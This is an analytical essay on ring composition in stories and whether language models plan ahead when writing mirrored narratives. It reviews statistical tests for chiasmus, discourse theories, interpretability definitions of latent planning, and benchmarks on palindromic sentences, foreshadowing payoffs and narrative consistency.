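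These calculations depend on what counts as an element. Edwards and Edwards require paired elements to share the same essential word, so synonyms do not qualify, and the passage must begin and end at a natural break. They also count every other repetition of a significant word or phrase, including those that break the pattern. No simple formula covers such cases, so a computer shuffles the elements, often millions of times, and counts how many arrangements contain a chiasm of the required length.

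Counting the repetitions that don't fit the pattern can change the result substantially. In *Truth or Cherry Picking*, Edwards and Edwards (2020) analyse the abstract of a physics paper by one of them, Boyd Edwards. Its repeated words form a five-pair chiasm (flow, reaction front, propagation, solutions, gaps, and back again), which he says he did not intend. If the analyst counts only the words that fit, L is 0.0011, which would look like strong evidence of design. Including two extra uses of "flow" and two other repeated words raises L to 0.044. The introduction to a computer manual yields nine pairs, which would be almost impossible by chance if nothing else were repeated. When all its repetitions are counted, random arrangements produce nine pairs about two-thirds of the time.

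In *When Are Chiasms Admissible as Evidence?*, Edwards and Edwards (2010) later proposed accepting a chiasm as evidence of intention only if P is below 0.05. Three of their fourteen entries pass. *Green Eggs and Ham* fails. So does "Hickory, Dickory, Dock", which has a P of 0.94 because it has only three pairs and they treat it as one of forty rhymes in a book. The rhyme's first line is presumably repeated at the end on purpose, and Edwards and Edwards acknowledge that a chiasm that fails the test may still be deliberate.

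It is less clear how strongly a pass supports design. Edwards and Edwards calculate a P of 0.00018 for Alma 36, a chapter of the Book of Mormon, and conclude with "99.98 percent certainty" that its chiasm was designed. But P is the probability of finding such a pattern if the order were random, not the probability that the order was random. Analysts had also proposed versions of this chiasm with 11 to 17 elements, and the 2010 paper allows the investigator to choose the version with the smallest P. The formula's count of opportunities includes the passages in the book but not the different ways of analysing each one.

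Random order is also a weak alternative to test against. A there-and-back story like Benzon's errand for milk would have a tiny P, an exception that Edwards and Edwards acknowledge. A small P can rule out a random arrangement of the parts, but it can't distinguish a ring planned from the start from a subject that was already symmetrical or a second half written by looking back at the first.

### Controls for machine-written rings

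The following three controls are proposals. Researchers in other fields have used similar procedures, but no one appears to have combined these controls in a study of model-written rings.

One way to reduce the risk of finding a ring by chance is to fix the section breaks before the model writes, for instance by asking for five numbered parts, so that the investigator has only one division to test. If each division of a story had a 1 in 120 chance of producing a ring by luck, and the divisions were independent, trying a hundred of them would produce at least one ring 57 per cent of the time. Real divisions of the same story overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be lower, but an investigator could try far more than a hundred, because a twenty-sentence story can be divided into five parts in 3,876 ways.

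The second is to compare each story with shuffled versions of itself. A program keeps the parts whole, changes their order, and scores each new version as it scored the original. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) uses a similar comparison for music. It ranks a symmetry measure for each piece among 199 artificial versions, then tests whether the pattern holds across pieces. If a story's parts were in random order, the original would have a 1 in 200 chance of scoring higher than all of 199 shuffled versions, provided there were enough different orders to choose from.

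Short rings have too few distinct arrangements for a single text to give strong evidence. Five parts can come in 120 orders, but the mirror score depends only on which part is central and which parts face each other, so eight orders share each score. That leaves 15 possible arrangements, so even a perfect five-part ring cannot have a p-value below 1 in 15. The limit is 1 in 105 with seven parts and 1 in 945 with nine. A study of short stories therefore needs many of them. By chance, only one or two of twenty independent five-part stories would be expected to beat all their rearrangements, so chance would be a very poor explanation if eight did. Stories written from the same prompt may resemble one another, though, so the analysis should treat them as a group. The music study's comparison of periods likewise moves all of a composer's pieces together.

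Another weakness of shuffling is that it breaks up the normal connections between neighbouring passages. In *A Statistical Exploration of Text Partition Into Constituents*, Yoffe, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Priestly verses in Genesis and Exodus differ in style from the rest. Scholars assign verses to the Priestly source in blocks, and neighbouring verses tend to be alike, so almost any division into blocks would look impressive compared with randomly scattered labels. To keep the blocks intact, Yoffe and colleagues slid the whole sequence of labels along the text, and they repeated their search for the best settings at every step. An investigator who tries several divisions of a story should likewise repeat the whole search on each shuffled version, and compare the best result from the original with the best from each shuffle.

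In a five-part ring, resemblance between neighbouring parts tends to lower the score, because neither mirrored pair is adjacent and four of the other eight pairs are. But many ordinary stories end where they began, with the same people in the same place, which makes the first and last parts more similar and so tends to raise the score. Shuffled versions do not show how common such endings are, so the investigator also needs ordinary stories by the same model, of the same length and divided in the same way.

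The third control is to use raters who do not know which stories are supposed to be rings. Edwards and Edwards report that Welch suggested giving an unmarked text to ten knowledgeable but uncoached readers to see whether most of them find the proposed structure. For a model's story, a better task might be to give readers the parts of the first half in order and those of the second half in random order, and ask them to match each part with its counterpart. Readers can recognise that a healing spring is the counterpart of a poisoned town even if the embeddings of the two parts are not similar, and the shuffling prevents them from matching parts by their position in the ring. The text will still give some clues to the original order, such as a dragon that is dead in one part and alive in another.

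The investigator would check whether the readers' matches run in reverse only after the readers have finished. A reader who guessed would get one match right on average, however many parts there were, which gives a simple baseline. The readers should also see ordinary stories and stories with parallel halves (A B C A' B' C'), because a reader who sees only rings may start to find them where there are none.

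## Ways to write a ring with and without a plan

If blind readers agree that a model's story is a ring, the model could have produced it in at least four ways. It could have written an outline and followed it. It could have used look-back, writing the first half as an ordinary story and then searching it for things to answer in the second half. It could have followed a template, a general pattern for ring-shaped stories learned from its training texts. Or it could have used latent planning, with part of the ending already present in its activations while it wrote the beginning.

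A model may also combine these routes, for example by taking the overall shape from a template, filling in most of the pairs by looking back at earlier scenes, and planning only the final scene. Stories written by different routes could look much alike, but the routes differ in what the model could have been preparing for when it wrote the first half.

### A ring from unfinished business

An old theory of conversation suggests how easily look-back could produce an elaborate form. *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) divides a discourse into segments, each with its own purpose. The active purposes sit on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. If a new segment serves the purpose of the segment before it, the new purpose goes on top. Once the speaker has satisfied a purpose, it comes off, and the one underneath becomes current again.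 When a discourse ends normally, the stack is empty.

Here is an invented story in five parts, with the problems that remain open after each.

| Part | What happens | Problems still open, latest last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A lighthouse lamp runs out of oil | lamp |
| B | The keeper sets off to buy more, but his boat leaks | lamp, boat |
| C | He asks a neighbour for pitch, and they make up an old quarrel | lamp, boat |
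| B' | He mends the boat | lamp |
| A' | He brings back the oil and lights the lamp | none |

The result is a ring, A B C B' A', which the writer could produce without knowing the ending. When writing A, the writer didn't have to know about the boat, and when writing B, they might not yet have invented the neighbour. They only had to deal with the latest unfinished problem first and stop when none remained. The pivot is the point where the writer stopped adding problems, so even a very clear turn in the middle of a story is weak evidence of a plan.

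People can produce a ring in conversation without planning it. In one of Grosz and Sidner's examples, a man is telling a mock computer system about companies and their employees. He starts to ask how to describe Bill, breaks off with "Whoops I forgot about ABC", describes the company ABC, and then says "Now back to Bill." He can't have planned this small ring (Bill, ABC, Bill), because he made the detour only when he noticed that he had left something out. Grosz and Sidner think that speakers rarely have a complete plan before they begin, and that even writers develop a text's structure of purposes while writing it.

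Unresolved problems in the plot explain some pairs better than others. In the St George legend, killing the dragon solves the problem of the tribute of sheep and children, and a quarrel between a king and his people gives a writer reason to add a reconciliation. But once the dragon is dead, the plot doesn't need a healing spring to match the poisoned town. To produce that pair by look-back, a writer has to search the earlier text for a detail worth answering, even if it leaves no problem to solve, and a language model can do this through attention.

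### Mirrored order and repeated order

The halves of a text can also run in parallel, A B C A' B' C'. This order is awkward for a stack because, after C, topic A is at the bottom and the writer can return to it only by removing B. In Grosz and Sidner's theory, a new segment can serve only a purpose that is still on the stack, so a writer who wants B again has to reintroduce it.

Linguists call a similar restriction the right-frontier constraint. If one draws a text as a tree that grows from left to right, a new passage can attach only along the right edge, either to the latest passage or to a larger unit that contains it. Returning to topic A therefore closes off topic B, which was opened after it. A writer who wants to return to every topic without reopening a closed one can do so only in mirrored order.

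Ruling out a random order is not enough to show a plan, because a writer without a plan who always returned to the most recent topic still open would produce an exact reversal every time, however many topics there were.

Rhetorical structure theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed to describe how the parts of a text fit together, also suits mirrored order. According to the summary in *A Problem for RST* (Moore and Pollack, 1992), a small set of relations connects consecutive elements in most coherent discourse. These relations, such as purpose, sequence and elaboration, join neighbouring passages into larger units, and those units into larger ones. In a ring, B, C and B' can form one unit, with A and A' on either side. In repeated order, the shortest stretch that contains both A and A' also contains B and C but not B' and C'. However, RST doesn't require B' to answer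 B, so a tidy RST tree doesn't show that a text is a ring.

A transformer doesn't need to keep a stack, because attention gives it access to all the earlier text at once. It can write in mirrored order by drawing on the latest unanswered part each time, or in repeated order by drawing on the earliest. Interpretability researchers have found components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) also describes a hypothetical version that copies the token that came before. Applied repeatedly to a list, an induction head reproduces it in order, and the hypothetical version reproduces it backwards. This is only an analogy, since the parts of a story are much bigger than tokens, but it gives no reason to think that reversal requires foresight.

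Hanna and Ameisen observed something much like look-back on a small scale when they traced how Qwen-3 models complete a rhyming couplet. The larger models usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound they had to match. A reader who saw only the finished couplet could easily think the model had planned the rhyme from the start.

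### Outlines and templates

Programs that wrote whole paragraphs in the 1980s often made plans that people could inspect. *Planning Coherent Multisentential Text* (Hovy, 1988) turned RST relations into steps for a planner. The planner starts with a goal, such as informing the reader of a sequence of events, and looks for a relation that would achieve it. It checks which of the available facts fit that relation and turns any unmet requirement into a further goal. It repeats this until it has a tree for the whole paragraph, and another program then writes the sentences. The paper's main example has seven facts, which can be arranged in 5,040 orders, and the planner produced three candidate paragraphs.

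The end of such a paragraph is already in place when the first sentence appears. A written outline gives a language model the same advantage. If the outline pairs a poisoned town with a healing spring, the model can choose poison for the opening because the spring is already planned for the ending. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) uses the name "plan-then-generate" for systems that first produce an overall plan and then write from it token by token.

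A model normally writes the outline one token at a time too, and it may have chosen the spring only when it reached the outline's last line, based on the first. So the first half of a story written from an outline can prepare well for the second, even if the model never planned further ahead than the next line of the outline. Outlining may be an excellent way to write a ring, but the resulting story provides little evidence of latent planning.

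A template fixes less in advance. *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (McKeown, 1982) describes a program that answered questions about a naval database using four templates, called schemas. The program gathered facts that might be relevant and chose a schema before writing anything. It then filled the schema one statement at a time, looking one step ahead and preferring the statement that connected best with the previous one. One schema introduces a thing, names its types, describes each type, and may finish by returning to the thing.

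With this schema, the program's answer to a question about vehicles formed a small ring. It begins with vehicles in general, lists two types (aircraft and water-going vehicles), describes the water-going vehicle, describes the aircraft, and ends with more facts about vehicles in general. The schema provides for the return at the end but doesn't require the reversal in the middle. The reversal could have come from picking up whichever type was listed last, or from an accident of how the database stored the types. An answer about guided projectiles uses the same schema and also ends where it began, but its middle describes the missile, then the torpedo, and then repeats them in the same order.

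A language model has presumably learned looser templates from the stories in its training data, many of which end with the image they opened with. Such a template could affect the first half, for instance by leading the model to open with a striking object that would be easy to bring back, but it would not favour any particular way of bringing it back.

Memorisation is the extreme case. If a model reproduces the legend of St George, any foresight in the text belongs to earlier storytellers.

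### What would count as latent planning

Two recent papers divide latent planning into forward and backward planning but define them slightly differently. In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations, at early positions, that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions. Backward planning is using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They consider planning successful if the representations help cause the goal tokens and if the tokens in between make the goal more likely.

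Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires causation. The model must have an internal representation of a specific token or concept, and that representation must cause the model to produce the token or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the planned item, meaning one in which the item fits (backward planning).

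A test for planning can require both that a representation of a later word leads the model to write that word and that it shapes the text before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" for any city, so the representation has not shaped the text before "Austin". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" can shape the text before the noun by making "an" more likely than "a".

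Forward planning of the healing spring would mean that some activation in the first half of the ring represents the spring and that changing it changes what appears in A'. Backward planning would mean that the same activation also affects the story leading up to A', perhaps by making the model mention sick townspeople in part B, where it would otherwise have mentioned only sheep.

Timing also matters, because an activation can influence only the text that comes after it. If the spring first appears in the activations during part C, it may explain something in part D but not the poison in part A. The spring could explain the poison only if the model represented the spring before writing "poison", possibly while still processing the prompt.

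It is harder to tell whether the text in between prepares for the ending. Maar and colleagues test this in couplets. They remove the last word of a second line that a model has written, then have the model supply the word again without seeing the first line. If the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme, the model should pick a word with that rhyme more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes.

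The regeneration test works for couplets because the first line settles the rhyme before the second line begins. In most stories, nothing comparable settles the ending. A writer who looks back at the first half and chooses an ending to suit it will often produce a similar ending on a second attempt, even without planning. The test can therefore be useful for a ring only if something other than the first half has determined what the ending should be.

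A writer might describe the poisoned town intending to mirror it later, but with no particular ending in mind. Her intention will affect the second half, and probably the first half too. She may give each part one clear subject, leave problems unsolved, and include details that would be easy to pick up again.

The definition in *What's the plan?* could cover her, since it requires only that the representation encode properties of the later text, and "answers part A" is a property. Hanna and Ameisen's definition could cover her only if mirroring counts as the planned concept. She hasn't planned the spring under either definition. It seems best to say she has planned the form but not the content. When a prompt asks for a ring, a language model doesn't even need to plan the form, because the request stays in the text and the model can attend to it at any point.

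Replacing one plan with another would help distinguish the cases. If an activation represents the spring, replacing it with one that represents a monument to the dead children should change the ending and the preparations for it. If the model represents only that later passages should mirror earlier ones, it has no representation of the spring to replace.

Plans can also be vague. Grosz and Sidner analyse a short essay whose main point, that adults should guard the young against too many movies, is stated only in the last of its sixteen clauses. They suggest that readers can work out a more general version earlier, partly from a question near the start about whether parents should let children go to the movies often. A writer might have "some kind of cure" in mind well before "a healing spring". An early representation of a cure could count as a plan for one, but it would be hard to tell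 apart from what the words alone suggest, because anyone who reads about a poisoned town might guess that a cure is coming.

### Whether training rewards planning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of human-written text from the real tokens before it, even where it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It might encourage planning. If an author wrote "poison" with a healing spring in mind, a model that could infer where the story was heading would predict "poison" better. The same ability would work as a plan when the model wrote its own stories.

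Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can have the opposite effect. They set aside the more familiar complaint that small errors build up as a model writes. (With a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 per cent.) That complaint is about failing to carry out a plan, while they ask whether a model would learn to plan at all. They accept that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution of texts, including texts by authors who plan.

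The test is a simple maze in which several paths lead outwards from a central starting point and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the correct path from the start. Only the first step is difficult, because every later point on the path has a single onward connection that the model can look up. The first step would be easy too if the model worked backwards from the goal.

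Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these mazes, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new mazes they did about as well as choosing a path at random. A model placed on a randomly chosen path nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Even models without pretraining could do the task after training on the same paths written in reverse, starting from the goal.

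Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that teacher forcing lets the model see the correct first step while it learns the later ones. The model can then fit the later steps by looking up connections, so it learns nothing from them about how to choose the first. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Changing the training objective can remove the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a method that other researchers had devised to speed up text generation. It hides the correct answer while the model learns to predict every step, and it worked on some of the easier mazes. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that another objective solved a version of the task reliably.

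In a ring, the equivalent shortcut is look-back. During training, the model sees the real part A while learning to predict A', so it can learn to match a poisoning with a healing without learning to choose the poisoning to set up the healing. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. They expect a teacher-forced model to learn to write resolutions that follow from the earlier text, but not to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, so its stories would have arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. They acknowledge that this would be hard to test, and the maze results come from models that are tiny by current standards.

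In a follow-up, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect in tasks that require a small leap ahead. One is an abstract version of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer needs the punchline first, although it comes last. In the task, a model sees many examples from a made-up family network, each listing two children and then their shared parent, and has to produce new ones. The natural method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. But during training the model can work out the parent from the children already listed, so it gets little practice at choosing the parent first. Instead, it has to learn which children go together, pair by pair.

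Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this makes learning inefficient but not impossible. For a network with *m* parents who have *n* children each, the natural method needs on the order of *m* × *n* examples and the pairwise method *m* × *n*². With 100 parents and 50 children each, that would be roughly 5,000 examples versus 250,000. They measured the share of a model's outputs that were valid, new and different from one another. Training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict several tokens at once raised that share nearly fivefold on this task and a related one.

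They also expect the advantage to shrink as the training set grows, so it is hard to say what their argument implies for models trained on a large part of the internet. Their argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for text it has written. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training may put more pressure on models to plan, because a model then has to deal with the consequences of its own early choices. If the score were for a whole story, an opening that gave the ending nothing to answer would lower it. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally did better on their planning measures than the base versions. This is consistent with the idea that later stages of training help, although it doesn't show which part of that training made the difference. Since current models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning,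 the case against teacher forcing is a reason to doubt that pretraining alone produces long-range planning, but it doesn't show that today's models lack it.

### Where a plan would show

The table lists the predictions for each route. They come from the arguments above, and nobody has yet tested them on rings written by models.

| Route | First half | Pivot | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
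| Explicit outline | Prepares for the endings in the outline | Comes where the outline puts it | Keeps to the outline, even when the first half suggests a better answer |
| Look-back | Reads like an ordinary story and would suit many endings | Comes when the model stops opening new topics | Answers whatever the first half happens to contain |
| Template | Has details that are easy to bring back, but favours no particular ending unless the model has memorised the story | Comes at a conventional place, such as a crisis | Uses familiar answers, such as a homecoming |
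| Latent planning | Prepares for a particular ending that is not yet in the text | May come early or late to suit the planned ending | Changes if someone alters the model's activations during the first half |

A good second half is weak evidence of latent planning, because every route can produce one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an investigator thinks latent planning and look-back are equally likely before reading a story. If a planning model would write a well-matched second half 90 per cent of the time and a look-back model 80 per cent of the time, then seeing one raises the probability of planning only from 50 to 53 per cent. A poor second half is also weak evidence against planning, since a model might have a plan and carry it out badly.

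The first half can be stronger evidence of planning than the second, because a look-back model writes the first half with no ending to prepare for. Suppose a planning model would include a detail that prepares for a particular ending in 40 per cent of first halves, and a look-back model in 10 per cent. If the probability of planning was 50 per cent beforehand, finding such a detail would raise it to 80 per cent.

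The investigator would have to decide in advance which ending and which details count, because a model that only looks back at its earlier text can make almost anything in the first half seem like preparation, as with the princess's girdle. Putting the ending in the prompt would establish what the first half should prepare for, but the model could then read the ending there. A couplet avoids this problem because its first line fixes the sound of the last word without revealing the word. A ring test needs a similar way to constrain a story's ending without revealing it.

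## How current models handle mirrored forms and delayed payoffs

There is no direct test of planning in ring composition, so the closest published evidence comes from studies of what models write when asked for symmetry and how well they follow up on details from earlier in a story. These studies mostly examine the finished text, not the models' activations. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, were no longer the strongest available by late 2026, so current models would probably do better.

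### Sentences in a palindrome

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts containing one to twelve instructions, drawn from 36 kinds. One kind asks for a set number of sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. The first sentence must have as many words as the last, the second as many as the second from last, and so on. The sentences don't have to correspond in meaning, so a program can check the result by counting words.

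The models followed this instruction 42 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, and 14 per cent of the time across all the prompts that included it. By comparison, they wrote the right number of sentences almost every time when that was the only instruction. The 42 per cent is an average over very different models. GPT-5.5 followed 98.4 per cent of all the instructions it received singly, and Kimi K2.6 followed 48.4 per cent. Formatting errors also lowered some models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags in only 47 per cent of its responses, and when the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any stray reasoning.

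Two answers to the same prompt for seven sentences show how differently models can approach the task. The table lists the word count of each sentence.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 8 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13 | 14 | 27 | 57 | 27 | 14 | 13 |

Claude 4.7 Opus drafted its sentences in visible reasoning, counted the words, found a sentence that was one word too long, fixed it and checked again. In its final answer, two of the three pairs were still off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B, a much older model, did no visible reasoning. It wrote four sentences and then repeated the third, the second and the first. Its counts match because the paired sentences are identical, which the prompt did not forbid.

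Llama plainly looked back at its first three sentences and copied them to make the last three, so the first three could have been about anything and of any length. Claude's method is better, but even without copying, a model can do this task without foresight. It can write three sentences of any length, add a middle one, count the length of the first three, and write three more to match. The difficulty is in the counting, so neither a pass nor a near miss like Claude's is much evidence of whether a model planned ahead.

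Reversed copying accounted for 19.4 per cent of all passes on this task, and without it the overall pass rate would fall from 14 to about 11 per cent. Such copying produced 83.3 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's passes but no more than 8 per cent of any Claude model's. Vasileva treats it as a loophole that a further instruction could close. A program that scores rings by the similarity of their mirrored parts has the same loophole, because a story that repeated its opening scenes word for word in reverse order would have identical pairs.

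Two other tasks in the benchmark come closer to requiring anticipation. In one, the first letters of the sentences must spell a word such as DREAM, and the models succeeded 99 per cent of the time when this was the only instruction. In the other, the *last* word of each sentence must begin with the right letter, and they succeeded 39 per cent of the time. A model can choose a suitable first word on the spot, but to end on a word beginning with D, it has to steer the sentence towards one or be lucky. The large gap suggests that many of these models find steering hard even within a single sentence, although the unfamiliar form may also be harder for other reasons. A rhyming couplet also constrains the end of the line, but here the prompt states the required letters.

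Stricter palindromes remain largely untested. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025), a study of rewriting prose without a chosen letter, leaves coherent palindromes to future work. It mentions a 21,012-word palindrome with no underlying story, which Peter Norvig produced by computer search in 2016. A very long text can evidently be symmetrical without anyone having planned its subject.

### Telling a model to plan first

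Performance fell steadily as the prompts grew longer. With eight instructions, the models followed any given one about 41 per cent of the time but all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so the chance of following them all was roughly the product of the chances of following each one. Failures may compound in the same way in a ring. For example, a hypothetical model that answered each part of the first half convincingly 90 per cent of the time, independently, would complete all five pairs of an eleven-part ring only 59 per cent of the time.

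One possible remedy is to have the model plan before it writes. Vasileva tested this with Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by adding a request for a plan to the start of each prompt. Because planning uses tokens, the models had the same token allowance in the control condition, but no request to plan. Without the request, the share of instructions they followed started at 93.0 per cent and was multiplied by 0.948 with each added instruction. With the request, it started at 90.2 per cent and was multiplied by 0.952. At seven instructions, both formulas give roughly 67 per cent.

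DeepSeek V4 Pro originally began to fail more than half its prompts at three instructions. In the control condition, it reached that point at five, only because it had more room to work. Comparing the planning prompt with the original results alone could easily have made this improvement look like an effect of planning.

Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote a plan every time they were asked, and DeepSeek did so 56 per cent of the time. But Claude 4.7 Opus had already drafted and revised without being asked in the palindrome example, so the request may have added little. Many of the tasks also depend on precise counting, and a plan that calls for a twelve-word sentence doesn't help a model that writes thirteen words and counts twelve. An outline might help more with a story, where the difficulty is finding events that mirror one another. The published figures cover the benchmark as a whole and don't give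 a separate result for the palindromes.

Asking the models to check and revise their own answers worked slightly better. It raised the share of prompts on which they followed every instruction by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude.

### Paying off a setup

Stories pose a different problem because the payoff must connect in meaning to the earlier detail. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel, and much later the reader learns that the thief wanted it so that a hound could learn his scent. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 629 such pairs from summaries of 148 books for *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*. The median distance between setup and payoff was 13 sentences, and a tenth of the payoffs came more than 45 sentences later. Language models found and filtered the pairs.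 Two human annotators then checked a sample of 100, and one accepted 89 while the other accepted 96.

In the main experiment, Yun and colleagues cut each summary off just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. Another model compared that sentence with the real payoff, scoring it 1 if it implied the same outcome, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. They compared ordinary prompting with a method that keeps a written list of unresolved setups, each with its payoff and the event that should trigger it. Once the trigger occurs, the method adds the payoff to the prompt as something the next passage must include.

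| Model | Ordinary prompt | With written commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.569 | 0.911 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.657 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.481 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.530 | 0.802 |

Every model improves a lot, but this is less surprising than it looks because the written commitments tell the model what the payoff is. The right-hand column mostly measures how well a model can carry out someone else's explicit plan. The left-hand column is more interesting for look-back. Most of its scores are close to 0.5, which a model would get by always writing something neutral. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to continue the story plausibly without resolving what it has left open. That is probably part of the explanation, but the scoring also penalises originality, since a model that found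 a clever use for the boot that Arthur Conan Doyle hadn't thought of would get at most half marks.

A second experiment gave models each summary one sentence at a time and tested whether they could identify when the payoff arrived, to within three sentences. With a plain description of the unresolved setup, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time, and a structured description with a trigger raised this to 69.8 per cent. The three smaller models tested scored between 4.5 and 25.8 per cent with the plain description and gained between 1.5 and 6.3 percentage points with the structured one.

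Most of the mistakes were early ones. With the plain description, GPT-4.1-mini reported a payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. The structured version reduced the early mistakes to 166. This was a reading task, but if models are equally prone to early payoffs when they write, mirrored order would be particularly hard for them, because the first detail in a ring is resolved last. A model that supplied the healing spring as soon as somebody in Silene fell ill would resolve the illness, but too early for the mirrored order.

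In both experiments, a human author had already planted the setup, and the models only had to handle what followed. The results therefore help show whether a model can respond to an earlier passage, which any way of producing a ring composition requires. They can't show whether a model writing its own story would plant a detail for a payoff it had already planned, such as a stolen boot in the third paragraph for a hound in the thirtieth.

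### Keeping a commitment and making one

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses interactive stories to test consistency over longer stretches. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns 100 film synopses into games in which a language model is the narrator. Each game has preset commitments, which are conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals the player must eventually achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays one of the characters and tries to disrupt the plot, for example by making an accusation before there is any evidence or rushing towards a later scene.

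After every turn, the same model, acting as an auditor, checks whether the narrator has contradicted an established fact, broken a commitment or ignored what the player did. The first confirmed conflict ends the game. The survival rate is the share of the 100 games that reach a given turn without one. GPT-5.2 had the highest survival rate of the six models after 20 turns, at 42 per cent. Kimi K2.5's games lasted fewer than three turns on average.

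A model can keep a game going longer while telling less of the story. GPT-5.2's games lasted 32.9 turns on average but covered only 9.9 per cent of the intended plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2's lasted half as long and covered 15.4 per cent. A cautious narrator can last many turns by letting very little happen. The most common failure was a contradicted fact, which occurred in 40 to 68 per cent of games, depending on the model. In one example, a character standing on a bridge turns up in a doorway without explanation. Broken commitments made up a minority of failures.

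Keeping a commitment means respecting what is already settled, which is a separate ability from planning. A model could represent the healing spring from the first line of the St George legend and still lose track of the story, bringing the dragon back to life in the last scene. Another might never contradict itself, yet represent the spring only when it reached the final paragraph. In NCP-Bench, the narrator doesn't even have to devise the commitments, but it has to keep them while the player keeps changing the circumstances.

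Two variations on the experiment, both with GPT-4o-mini as narrator, support this distinction. Ma and colleagues first replaced the disruptive player with a cooperative one. The average game length rose from 22 to 46 turns, and the share of games with a broken commitment fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Contradicted facts hardly changed, falling from 60 to 56 per cent. So the player's pressure explains many of the broken commitments but few of the contradictions.

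In the other variation, the narrator had a memory system called HiAgent, which summarises what has happened so far. With the disruptive player, broken commitments fell from 26 to 4 per cent. Better notes would not have fixed an inability to plan so readily, so many of the original failures were probably failures of memory. But the narrator also ignored the player's actions in 38 per cent of games, up from 13 per cent, perhaps because the summaries left out details of those actions.

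The exact rates depend somewhat on the auditor. GPT-5.2 found a conflict in all 100 of GPT-4o-mini's runs, while each of the other two auditors found five runs without one. The broad pattern seems sound, since human experts who reviewed 100 of the results disputed only four.

### Recognising a ring

Recognising a mirrored form is easier to test than writing one, and people have been testing it informally since ChatGPT came out. In December 2022, Benzon asked ChatGPT what ring composition was and got an acceptable definition that was too vague to be useful. He asked again in August 2023, using the standard version rather than the GPT-4 one, and got a much more detailed answer. He then gave it the legend of St George.

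ChatGPT first answered that the story ran in a line from problem to resolution. Benzon clicked thumbs-down, and ChatGPT gave a second answer, which he thought was better. He then gave ChatGPT his own division of the story into parts, and it correctly explained how the parts matched. He very tentatively concluded that ChatGPT had identified a ring once.

That caution was reasonable, because the thumbs-down hinted that the first answer was wrong and Benzon had already done much of the analysis by dividing the text into parts. He acknowledged that he didn't know whether ChatGPT could have produced the division itself. One reader of his account couldn't see strong parallels between all the pairs and remarked that anybody who realised what Benzon wanted could have written that 1 mirrors 1' and 2 mirrors 2'. Literary critics can also assert parallels that are weak.

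*From LLM mechanisms to ring composition*, a 2025 working paper, records a longer conversation between Benzon and Claude 3.5. According to its abstract, they found that women's roles at the beginning and end of *Heart of Darkness* give the book a ring composition. This is only one outer pair, and Benzon had earlier failed to find strong parallels between the book's sections. The paper is an exploratory discussion, not a test, and it lists detecting rings by computer as a challenge for future research.

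Newer models are much better at naming a pattern when the possibilities are limited, as in *GEB-Bench*. Benzon wants a model that can take any text and report whatever form it has, which is harder. Rings may be uncommon, and even small chiasms are rare in modern English. *Computational Discovery of Chiasmus in Ancient Religious Text* cites a search through about 200 of Winston Churchill's speeches that found only seven chiasms.

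Because rings are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 1,000 texts in a collection are rings. A model that recognised 90 per cent of them and wrongly accepted 10 per cent of the other texts would report 116 rings, of which only 18 would be real.

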